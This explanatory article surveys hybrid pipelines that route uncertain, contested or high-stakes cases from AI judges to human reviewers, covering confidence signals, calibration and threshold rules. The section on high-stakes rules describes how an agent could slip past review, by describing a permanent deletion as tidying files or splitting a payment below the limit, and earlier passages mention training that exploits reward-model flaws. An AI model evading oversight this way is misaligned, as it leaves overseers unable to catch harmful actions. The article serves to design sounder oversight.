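# Hybrid pipelines that send uncertain or contested cases from AI judges to humans

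## What does a pipeline that divides judging between AI and people look like?

In a hybrid judging pipeline, a language model judges most cases and a routing rule sends the rest to a person. The model, called an AI judge, rates, compares or approves outputs. Developers use these pipelines to label training data for language models, evaluate what models produce, moderate online content and approve the actions of AI agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line). An AI judge is faster and cheaper than a person. But when people see only the cases the routing rule selects, it is hard to tell from the outside whether they are overseeing the system or only answering the questions it generates.

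### Preference labels and reward models

The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. RLHF starts with a person reading two responses to the same prompt and recording which is better. This record is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred the second.

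From many such labels a developer fits a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a single score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the labels:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives A an 88% chance. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without it training can exploit flaws in the scores instead of improving the responses. A mistake in the labels can therefore do more damage than its share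 of the data would suggest.

The original form of this pipeline, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Using human feedback directly as the reward would have been prohibitively expensive, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and a reward model scored the rest. The researchers trained several reward predictors and sent people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They described this routing rule as crude, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

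Labels on text cost much more than clicks on short clips. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost about $100,000 or more from people and under $1,000 from a model. Human labels also take time to collect. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks, buyers expect to discard much of the early batches, and they have to book labellers for mathematics or code weeks ahead.

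Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labellers with an AI judge and leaves the rest of the training mostly unchanged. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but consistent bias does not. If an AI judge favours long answers, the reward model will learn to treat length as quality. Lambert also reports that, once tests go beyond chat, sending a set of difficult cases to people and most of the data to AI seems to work better.

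### The AI judge as a stand-in for an overseer

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on clips, described the underlying idea in 2014 and called it approval-directed agents. For each action it could take, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate that action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Most worries about advanced AI concern machines that instead pursue a goal, where a slight error in the goal can be disastrous.

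Christiano saw an advantage in having the overseer judge only the next action, which is a much smaller task than specifying what a good future looks like. He also expected errors to be milder. If the overseer is apathetic and rates superficially, the agent behaves halfheartedly, and someone will probably notice. The drawback is that quality is limited, because the agent takes only actions that look good both to it and to the overseer. In chess, it would pass over a brilliant move if the overseer could not see its merit.

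The main weakness is the overseer's mistakes. He may rate a bad action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find that action. To address this, Christiano proposed making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that it would not look for such errors. A fair objection is that this only moves the errors to the internal steps, since the overseer can misjudge those too.

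An AI judge is a practical version of the estimate in this scheme. Nobody can ask the overseer about every output, so the pipeline uses a prediction of what he would say. The prediction has authority only as far as it matches his judgment. Developers measure this match as human agreement, the share of the AI judge's verdicts that coincide with the human label (usually the majority label where several people have answered). This is a weaker standard than Christiano's, because his overseer thinks at length, while the contractors in the 2017 experiments averaged three to five seconds per comparison. An AI judge can therefore reach high human agreement by reproducing quick impressions.

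The 2014 proposal also included an early form of routing. Christiano imagined training a model on his own choices between two methods, then letting it pick a method or ask him for more examples. Similarly, an agent that might badly misunderstand its overseer could treat consulting him as an action he would approve of. In both cases, the machine asks the overseer about a choice only when its own estimate prompts it to.

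### One comparison on its way through

Suppose an AI judge receives the two answers about the South African president. A common way to get its verdict comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt contains the conversation, a principle for choosing, the two responses labeled A and B, and the opening words of the judge's answer. The developer takes the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to one. If the results are 0.04 for Zuma and 0.96 for Ramaphosa, the verdict is Ramaphosa, and 0.96 can serve as its confidence, a number meant to express how likely the verdict is to be right.

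A judge's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that 80% of verdicts given 80% confidence are correct. Bai and colleagues found their probabilities reasonably well calibrated when the model answered directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it typically settled on one option before giving its verdict, and the probabilities ended up near 0 or 1 even for hard cases.

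The routing rule then checks the confidence against a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the verdict stands because its confidence is 0.96. The comparison becomes an accepted case, and its label enters the training data without a person looking at it. If the split had been 0.45 to 0.55, the comparison would have become an escalated case and gone to a person, whose label would replace the AI judge's.

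In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues applied a rule of this kind at Google DeepMind to 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses that needed fact-checking. They sampled their AI judge 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid samples that gave that verdict as the confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.62, the pipeline sent 280 sentences to people. The AI judge kept about 85% of the sentences, a share called the pipeline's coverage.

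Now suppose the AI judge's knowledge is out of date and it gives 0.96 to Zuma. The case still passes the threshold, so it never reaches a person who knows who the president is. The result is an unflagged error, which is a wrong verdict on an accepted case.

Real pipelines can handle cases in more ways than these. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge to label a whole dataset, trains a reward model on those labels, and ranks every pair by how strongly the reward model's scores support the AI judge's label. Pairs near the bottom of the ranking go to people. At the very bottom, where the scores contradict the label outright, the pipeline reverses the label without human review.

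### Grounds for escalation, and what is at stake in each use

Pipelines most often send a case to a person because the AI judge has low confidence in its verdict. This requires a usable sign that the verdict may be wrong, such as a probability or a tally of the judge's verdicts across repeated samples.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a paper on content moderation, looks for disagreement among several AI agents by checking whether they reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons.

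*Knowing When to Escalate* argues that escalation should depend on the agents' reasons as well as on how much they disagree. Its method distinguishes agents that agree for different reasons from agents that disagree for the same reason. On the paper's test set, the method was better than simpler measures at identifying items on which human annotators disagreed, but it had not yet been tried with working moderators.

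People sometimes disagree even when nobody has made an error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human and AI labelling, repeatedly encountered pairs so ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context that trained annotators could not confidently say which response was better. A case is contested when informed people give different answers and more labels do not remove the disagreement. If the pipeline sends such a case to one person, the label depends on who that person is.

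The stakes of a case don't depend on the AI judge's assessment of it. If an agent is about to delete a company's database, a rule based on stakes stops it and calls a person even if the judge is 99% confident in its verdict. Stakes can also affect the threshold for sending a case to a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a moderation system in which a second, smaller model estimates whether the AI judge's verdict is correct, and the routing rule weighs that estimate against the operating costs of trusting the verdict or paying for a review.

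The four uses differ mostly in the consequences of an unflagged error. In training data, it is one wrong label among many thousands and does harm only if it is part of a pattern. In evaluation, it shifts a score, and somebody may choose the worse model. In moderation, it takes down a legitimate post or leaves an abusive one up, which harms a particular user. An agent's action may be impossible to undo. The uses also differ in how long they can wait for a reviewer. A training label can wait a week, but an agent sits idle until someone answers, which gives its user a reason to want fewer questions.

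### Dividing by subject, and escalating to another model

A pipeline can also divide judging by subject rather than case by case, as Bai and colleagues did. Crowdworkers supplied 135,296 comparisons of which response was more helpful, and an AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons of which was less harmful. For each comparison, the AI judge applied one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. People chose the principles but labelled no harmlessness comparisons. The researchers could have used both human and AI labels for both subjects, but they wanted to show that the method worked without human labels for harm.

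Constitutional AI used its AI judge's uncertainty to train the reward model, not to choose cases for people to review. When the judge favored one response over another by only 55% to 45% on harmlessness, a pipeline that routes case by case would have sent the comparison to a person. Constitutional AI instead used 0.55 as the training label, so the reward model learned a weak preference rather than a firm one. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it became overconfident, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60%.

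With a fixed division, people know in advance which subject they will judge, and the AI judge's confidence doesn't affect which cases they see. However, the AI judges every case in the other subject, including the hardest. Case-by-case routing sends people hard cases from every subject, but only if the signal identifies them as hard.

"Escalate" can also mean sending a case to another model rather than to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a framework for evaluating model outputs, selects which of several judge models to trust on each case, so a case can pass from one model to another without reaching a person. The framework is meant to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with human judgments, but it doesn't require a person to review the escalated cases. This can be a sensible way to save money, and the paper reports that it often achieved higher precision than using the strongest judge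 for every case. It adds less as oversight. A stronger model may correct a weaker one's mistakes, but if both learned the same falsehood, the second will confirm it, and no person is better informed.

### Three tests of effective oversight

Whether people remain in charge of such a pipeline depends on more than how many cases they see. Three tests make a workable yardstick.

When a case goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer's judgement has to decide it. That doesn't happen if the pipeline lets the AI judge outvote the reviewer. It also doesn't happen, though less visibly, if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first and goes along with it. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the AI when they were shown its explanation, confidence and label.

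People also need a way to find errors in the cases they do not see. Reviewing the escalated cases is not enough, because the routing rule chose those cases for being unusual. A further check is needed, such as a random audit, in which people review cases drawn by chance, whatever the AI judge's confidence. Xu and colleagues include a small, related check before the main work begins, in which people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from the region where the labels seem safest. Low agreement there would show that the AI judge had badly misread the task, but a sample that small would probably miss a narrower fault.

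Finally, they have to be able to change the routing rule by raising the threshold, reserving a class of cases for people, or taking the AI judge off a subject. Otherwise, a person who discovers a pattern of errors can correct only the examples in front of them.

In Constitutional AI, crowdworkers supplied evidence, and the researchers who designed the pipeline decided how to change its principles. The researchers used the crowdworkers' labels to train for helpfulness, and the crowdworkers' comparisons of the finished models showed them how the harmlessness training had turned out. When the researchers noticed that overtrained models grew harsh or padded their replies with stock reassurance, they rewrote some of the principles.

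## Which signals send a case to a person?

Sending low-confidence cases to people works only if the AI judge's wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. Otherwise, people receive a roughly random selection of cases, and most errors go uncorrected.

### Two measures of a confidence signal

Suppose an AI judge gives ten verdicts. Five come with 90% confidence, and four of those are right. The other five come with 60% confidence, and two of those are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in the first group and by 20 points in the second. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Here it is 0.15. In general, researchers sort $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence and compute

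$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$.

A second measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Confidence drawn at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes. Six of the ten verdicts above are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict. The right verdict has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

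A judge can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on the other. If a judge is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every verdict, its ECE is a perfect zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence can't help decide which cases to send to a person. A judge with the same accuracy that attaches 99% to its right verdicts and 98% to its wrong ones has a very poor ECE of about 0.39, but its AUROC is 1, and sending every verdict below 98.5% to a person would catch every error.

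For routing, the order in which a signal ranks verdicts matters more than its exact values, because developers can correct the values with human labels. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fitted the scores of eight judges to human choices and brought the mean ECE down to 0.050. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the order, so it can't fix a signal that ranks verdicts badly. ECE is also an average, so a low value can hide poor calibration among the highest scores, where the accepted cases are. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) criticise ECE for this in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

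### The probability of the verdict token

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability of the token (a word or piece of a word) in which the judge gives its verdict, as in the example about the South African president. Reading it requires no extra calls to the model.

The probability an AI judge assigns to its verdict token often fails as a signal because it is nearly always close to 1. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source documents and return an analysis and a verdict in a fixed format. On three public benchmarks, more than 99% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999, and the AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.37 to 0.52. Three open-weight Qwen3.5 models did worse, at 0.32 to 0.49. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones, so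 escalating the least confident cases would have been worse than choosing cases at random.

A likely reason is that the judge writes its analysis before its verdict. The probability of the verdict token therefore reflects how well the verdict follows from the analysis, which may itself be wrong. Bai and colleagues had the same problem in 2022 when their judge reasoned first.

Some results are better. On Qi and colleagues' own production checks at Indeed, the job site, the same signal from GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.995. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, compared several scores for open-weight judges and found that token probability matched human preferences best. They read it at the first token the judge produced, before any reasoning. This fits the explanation above, although their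 tasks and models also differed.

Qi and colleagues propose looking for contradictions in the judge's analysis instead. For example, a verdict gets lower confidence if the judge finds support for most claims in a text and then fails the text. A small fitted model combines this signal with other features, such as whether the analysis's quotations occur in the source. With GPT-5.4-mini on three of Indeed's checks, the method flagged 18 to 23% of verdicts, and those contained 71 to 88% of the errors. It works poorly when the judge's reasoning is consistent with a wrong verdict. In 59% of the errors on one fact-checking benchmark, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict. The method also applies only to checking claims against evidence, so it can't route preference labels.

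Many developers can't use token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Qi and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 returns them only when reasoning is switched off.

### Confidence stated in words

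A developer can instead ask the judge to state its confidence in each verdict as a number from 0 to 100, which any model can do. These numbers are reputed to be too high and to cluster on a few round values. If half of all verdicts come with a stated confidence of 90, a developer who uses a threshold has to either accept all of those verdicts or escalate all of them.

Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of responses in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose correctly on 49.7% of them, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. The ECE was worse when confidence was measured by token probability (0.45) or by agreement over ten repeated prompts (0.47). More accurate judges tended to be better calibrated. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini chose correctly on 74% of pairs and had an ECE of 0.16.

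Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Hsiao tested judges released up to early 2026 on 2,700 examples that required deciding whether a text was faithful to its source. He compared a plain request for a confidence score with a longer prompt, in which he warned the judge that it had been overconfident and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. The table gives the calibration error, computed with equal numbers of cases in each bin.

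| Judge | Plain request | With warning and two-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The longer prompt helped every model, and nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. A warning could improve calibration just by lowering all the scores, which would not improve how they rank the cases. Hsiao did find that the scores spread out more, which at least allows more choices of threshold.

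The newer GPT and Claude models were worse calibrated than their predecessors on this task. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, also found that newer models were not always better calibrated. The next model may therefore not fix the problem.

Whether stated confidence beats token probability depends on the judge and the task. For GPT-4-turbo on chatbot responses, *Trust or Escalate* measured an AUROC of 0.550 for stated confidence and 0.642 for token probability. Hsiao found that stated confidence held up better than token probability on subjective tasks with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, reversing the result for older GPT models. In a test on 490 pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also found that stated probabilities were closer to the outcomes, with an average gap of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.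 Where the token probability for response A averaged 0.98, A had won only 61% of the time. A developer who replaces the judge or the signal therefore has to test the routing again, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

### Agreement over repeated samples

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt because they draw each token at random according to its probability. Jain and colleagues therefore measured their fact-checking judge's confidence by the agreement among 50 runs. The method works with any model, but 50 runs cost about 50 times as much as one.

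Asking a judge the same question repeatedly can show that its answers vary, but it can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but no less accurate. It reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 36% of those.

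Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with newer Claude models and saw a similar pattern. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% of the time for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are exam questions, some with doubtful answer keys, so the percentages don't carry over to judging. But high agreement should still be an unreliable sign of correctness there, because a model can also repeat the same misconception fifty times when it judges.

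Some of the agreement had nothing to do with content. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions. Similarly, if a judge comparing two responses favours whichever comes first, fifty runs in the same order will agree but provide little evidence of which response is better. Presenting the pair in both orders exposes this bias and takes only one extra run. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* averages its judges' scores over both orders for this reason.

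The number of samples is easier to reduce than the blind spot. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers converged cut sampling by 60% without increasing errors.

### Simulated Annotators

If a judge repeats itself too faithfully, one remedy is to vary the prompt. *Trust or Escalate* does this with a method called Simulated Annotators. The developer collects a few preference labels from each of several human annotators, typically five labels from each of five people. The judge then sees the new comparison five times, each time after the examples from a different annotator. The method averages the probabilities over the five prompts, takes the response with the higher average as the verdict, and uses that average as the confidence:

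$$c(x) = \max_{y}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

Here $x$ is the comparison, $y$ is a possible verdict, $N$ is the number of simulated annotators and $E_j$ is the set of examples from annotator $j$. Suppose the five prompts give response A probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.14. The verdict is A, with a confidence of 0.64. A single prompt could easily have given a confidence of 0.99, and the case would have been accepted.

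The original results were strong, though the judges tested are now several generations old. Compared with token probability, the method lowered GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot responses. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, improved even more. Its ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.075, and its AUROC rose from 0.457, which is worse than chance, to 0.632.

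It is less clear that the gain comes from simulating annotators. As a control, the researchers kept the example comparisons but randomized their labels. GPT-4-turbo still reached an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705 on AlpacaEval, about four-fifths of the improvement it showed with real labels. Most of the benefit there seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging. On a second benchmark, of summaries, random labels again produced most of the improvement in ECE but hardly improved AUROC, so real labels did help with the ranking. Labels from individual annotators were only slightly better than majority labels, so developers who have just one label per case lose little.

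The method also picked out cases that people find hard to settle. On Chatbot Arena comparisons that the pipeline declined to judge, 82% of human annotators on average agreed with the majority label, compared with 90% on those it accepted. Low-confidence cases therefore include both those where the judge is likely to be wrong and those where people disagree about the right answer.

Simulated Annotators did less well in later tests. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried the method on several open-weight judges in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. With Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval, AUROC rose only from 0.599 with token probability to 0.616. On HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, it rose from 0.551 to 0.654. They also found ranges of confidence in which human agreement did not rise with confidence, which weakens an assumption behind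 the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. Jin and colleagues were promoting their own trained estimator, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but that doesn't easily explain the small gain on AlpacaEval.

There seem to be no results for the strongest judges of 2026. One obstacle is that the method averages token probabilities, which many of those models don't provide. A developer could instead measure confidence as the share of simulated annotators who choose the more popular response, but with five annotators and two responses, that share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Finer steps need more prompts, and five prompts already cost five times as much as one.

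### Agreement among different judges

A pipeline can also use a panel of different models, accepting a verdict when enough of them agree and sending the case to a person when they split. Models from different developers are less likely to share a training quirk than repeated runs of one model. They do still share some errors, and the pipeline won't escalate a case when enough of the models make the same one.

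The share of judges who agree on a verdict is not the probability that it is right, and more elaborate ways of combining votes can be badly overconfident. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) set a confidence threshold of 0.9 on JudgeBench. A plain majority vote cleared it on 15% of items. A statistical model that estimated confidence from the judges' votes cleared it on 87%, but only 77.7% of the verdicts it accepted were right. In a pipeline, the other 22.3% would have been unflagged errors.

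A single threshold may also not suit every judge on a panel, because the judges' scores can fall on different scales. Cheng and colleagues score each judge by how far its token probability lies from an even split, so a probability of 0.55 for one response gives a score of 0.05. In their example, a suitable threshold is about 0.05 for one model and 0.20 for another. If both have to clear 0.20, the first model counts as undecided on nearly every case, and the panel in effect loses a member. Cheng and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each judge, then raise or lower the thresholds together, keeping their ratio fixed, until the panel's error rate on human-labelled cases is acceptable.

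### Rules for high stakes

All of these signals come from the AI judges' output, so they don't flag errors that the judges make confidently and consistently. A rule based on stakes can still send such a case to a person, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do, however confident the judge is. These rules commonly cover certain subjects (a post about suicide, a medical question), actions that nobody can undo (deleting records, sending money) and actions with a legal effect (refusing a loan, signing a contract). If a pipeline had reserved all questions about current office-holders for people, a person would have seen the answer naming Jacob Zuma.

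High stakes alone don't send a case to a person. Cheng and colleagues point out that small misjudgements in mental-health support can have severe consequences, and one of their three datasets consists of emotional-support conversations. Their method still accepts the AI judges' verdicts when the judges are confident, whereas a rule based on stakes would send high-stakes cases to a person regardless of confidence.

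A stakes rule depends on classifying the case, which ordinary software can sometimes do. For example, the program that carries out an agent's commands can detect one that deletes a database and hold it until a person approves. This is reliable for commands on a predefined list, but a filter that looks for "delete" will let through a script that does the same damage by overwriting every record with blanks.

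Subjects and legal effects are harder to detect, since someone has to read the case to recognise them. The pipeline is meant to spare people from reading every case, so the reader is usually another model, or the AI judge itself with a different prompt. The rule therefore still depends on a model's competence. Recognising that a post is about self-harm takes less skill than deciding whether it should stay up, but errors in the two tasks are likely to occur on the same posts. A model that doesn't recognise a slang term for suicide will probably classify the post as low-stakes and also approve it as harmless.

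Even a good classifier can miss some high-stakes cases and flag many that aren't. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 cases are high-stakes, and a model recognises 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Reviewers then receive 950 high-stakes cases and 1,980 others, so about two-thirds of their queue is false alarms. The 50 missed cases are routed by confidence, with nothing to mark them as high-stakes. The obvious way to shorten the queue is to make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more high-stakes cases.

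The stakes of an agent's action are harder to classify because the classifier may be reading the agent's own description of what it is about to do. A description such as "tidying up old files" can make a permanent deletion sound reversible. An agent can also split one large payment into ten that each fall below the limit, whether or not it intends to avoid review. A rule is harder to get around if it uses the command itself, the running total of payments and whether a backup exists, rather than the agent's description, and if it treats unclassifiable actions as high-stakes.

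## How is the line between accepting and escalating drawn?

A confidence signal only ranks cases, so the developer still has to decide how far down the ranking to accept the AI judge's verdicts. Developers can set this threshold in three main ways: compare the cost of an error with the cost of a review, compare the judge's accuracy with the reviewer's, or choose a maximum error rate for accepted cases. These methods can give very different thresholds for the same judge and signal.

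### Weighing errors against reviews

Suppose a review costs $2 and an error costs $20. If a verdict has a 15% chance of being wrong, accepting it costs $3 on average, so a review is worth paying for. If the chance is 5%, accepting it costs $1, and the review is a waste of money. The break-even point is 10%. In general, if $p$ is the chance that the verdict is wrong, the pipeline should escalate when

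$$p \cdot c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{review}}$$

The rule accounts for the cost of an error, but it is only as reliable as $p$. If an error costs $20,000 instead of $20, a review is worth its cost once the chance of error exceeds 0.01%. No judge's confidence is accurate enough to distinguish a 0.005% chance from a 0.02% chance, so in practice the developer has to send every case with such high stakes to a person.

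*LLM Performance Predictors* applies a cost rule to content moderation. The AI judge answers with a single digit for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't cover this". A simple linear model then predicts whether the judge is right. Its inputs are the probabilities of the possible answers (the highest, the gap between the top two, and how spread out they are), the judge's stated confidence, and whether the judge chose one of the two inconclusive answers. For the text dataset, the researchers trained this model on about 3,500 examples for which they knew whether the judge had been right.

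The predictor ranked verdicts well on text, with an AUROC of 0.93 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal. On short videos in 12 languages, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

To set the threshold, the researchers priced a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly wage, and an error at the revenue the business would expect to lose from customers leaving because of it. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so the rule above escalates a verdict only if it has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. A verdict with a 50% chance of being wrong would stand. The price of an error leaves out the harm to a user who loses a legitimate post or receives an abusive one, unless that user stops being a customer. The choice of that price determines how many verdicts people review.

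The researchers' own formula gives a different line:

$$C = c_{\text{error}} \cdot (\text{missed errors}) + (c_{\text{review}} - c_{\text{error}}) \cdot (\text{caught errors}) + c_{\text{review}} \cdot (\text{needless reviews})$$

This double-counts the benefit of catching an error. The first term covers only missed errors, so it already leaves out caught ones, but the second term subtracts the penalty for them again. The double counting lowers the break-even chance of error from 64% to 32%.

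It also makes the savings look much larger than they were. For GPT-4o-mini on the text dataset, the reported cost fell from $127 when the pipeline trusted every verdict to $38 with the predictor. The published totals imply that the pipeline caught about 100 of the 150 errors by sending 148 cases to people. At about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review, the 50 missed errors cost about $42 and the reviews about $80, for a total of about $122. That is a saving of 4% instead of 70%. For the other six models on that dataset, the same calculation gives totals that range from about the same as trusting every verdict to roughly $36 more.

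The predictor may still be useful. The researchers tuned its threshold to the faulty formula, and tuning it to the plain cost would probably work better. The predictor also needed far fewer reviews than the simpler signals they tested. With GPT-4o-mini, it needed 148, while the best of those signals needed 331.

Both versions of the rule assume that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 10% of the escalated cases wrong, a review lowers the chance of error from $p$ to 10% instead of to zero. With a cost ratio of 0.64, escalation is then worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds 74%.

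### Comparing the judge with the reviewer

Some cases that are hard for the judge are as hard or harder for the human reviewer. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right about an obscure legal question, and the available reviewer, who isn't a lawyer, has a 55% chance. Escalating that case makes the label less likely to be right. On another case, the judge might have a 90% chance and the reviewer a 99% chance, because the answer depends on local knowledge that the reviewer has. A threshold on the judge's confidence would escalate the legal question first, even though only the other case benefits from review.

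Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the reviewer's accuracy into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag treat the judge's verdict and the routing decision as one problem. Let $h(x)$ be the judge's verdict on case $x$, $m$ the person's answer and $y$ the correct answer. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the pipeline escalates the case and 0 if it accepts the verdict. The loss to minimise is the expected number of wrong final answers:

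$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\bigr]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An accepted case therefore adds to the loss when the judge is wrong, and an escalated case adds to it when the person is wrong. For each case, the best choice is whichever of the two is less likely to be wrong, so the optimal rule is

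$$r^*(x) = 1 \quad\text{when}\quad P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the best possible judge on this kind of case. If a review costs money, the person's accuracy has to exceed that accuracy by more than $c_{\text{review}}/c_{\text{error}}$. The cost rule is the special case where the person is always right.

A model can't easily learn from this loss directly, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag give the model one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible verdicts and train it on a smooth substitute:

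$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. The second rewards it for giving a high probability to "defer" on cases that the person answered correctly. After training, the pipeline escalates a case when "defer" is the most probable output. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the optimal rule.

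Training data for this method is hard to get because every case needs both the person's answer and the correct answer. In fact-checking, a developer can get both by having an expert settle a sample that ordinary reviewers have already labelled. In preference labelling, there is usually no correct answer apart from what people choose. If the reviewer's own label is used as the correct answer $y$, the reviewer is right by definition, and the rule escalates everything. A developer can instead compare each reviewer with the majority of several others, but this requires several labels per case. The comparison also goes out of date when the reviewers change, become tired or start to copy the judge.

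### Testing a threshold on labelled cases

Neither rule puts a limit on how many accepted verdicts are wrong. *Trust or Escalate* sets the threshold so that such a limit holds. The developer chooses an error target $\alpha$, such as 10%, and an error level $\delta$, which is the tolerated chance that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks the target. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

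$$P(\text{verdict matches the human label} \mid \text{verdict accepted}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The developer first has people label a random sample of cases, called the calibration set. For a given threshold, suppose the judge's confidence is high enough on $n$ of these cases, and $k$ of those verdicts disagree with the human label. The raw error rate $k/n$ could be low by luck, so the test uses an upper bound on the true rate:

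$$\hat{R}^{+} = \max\bigl\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\bigr\}$$

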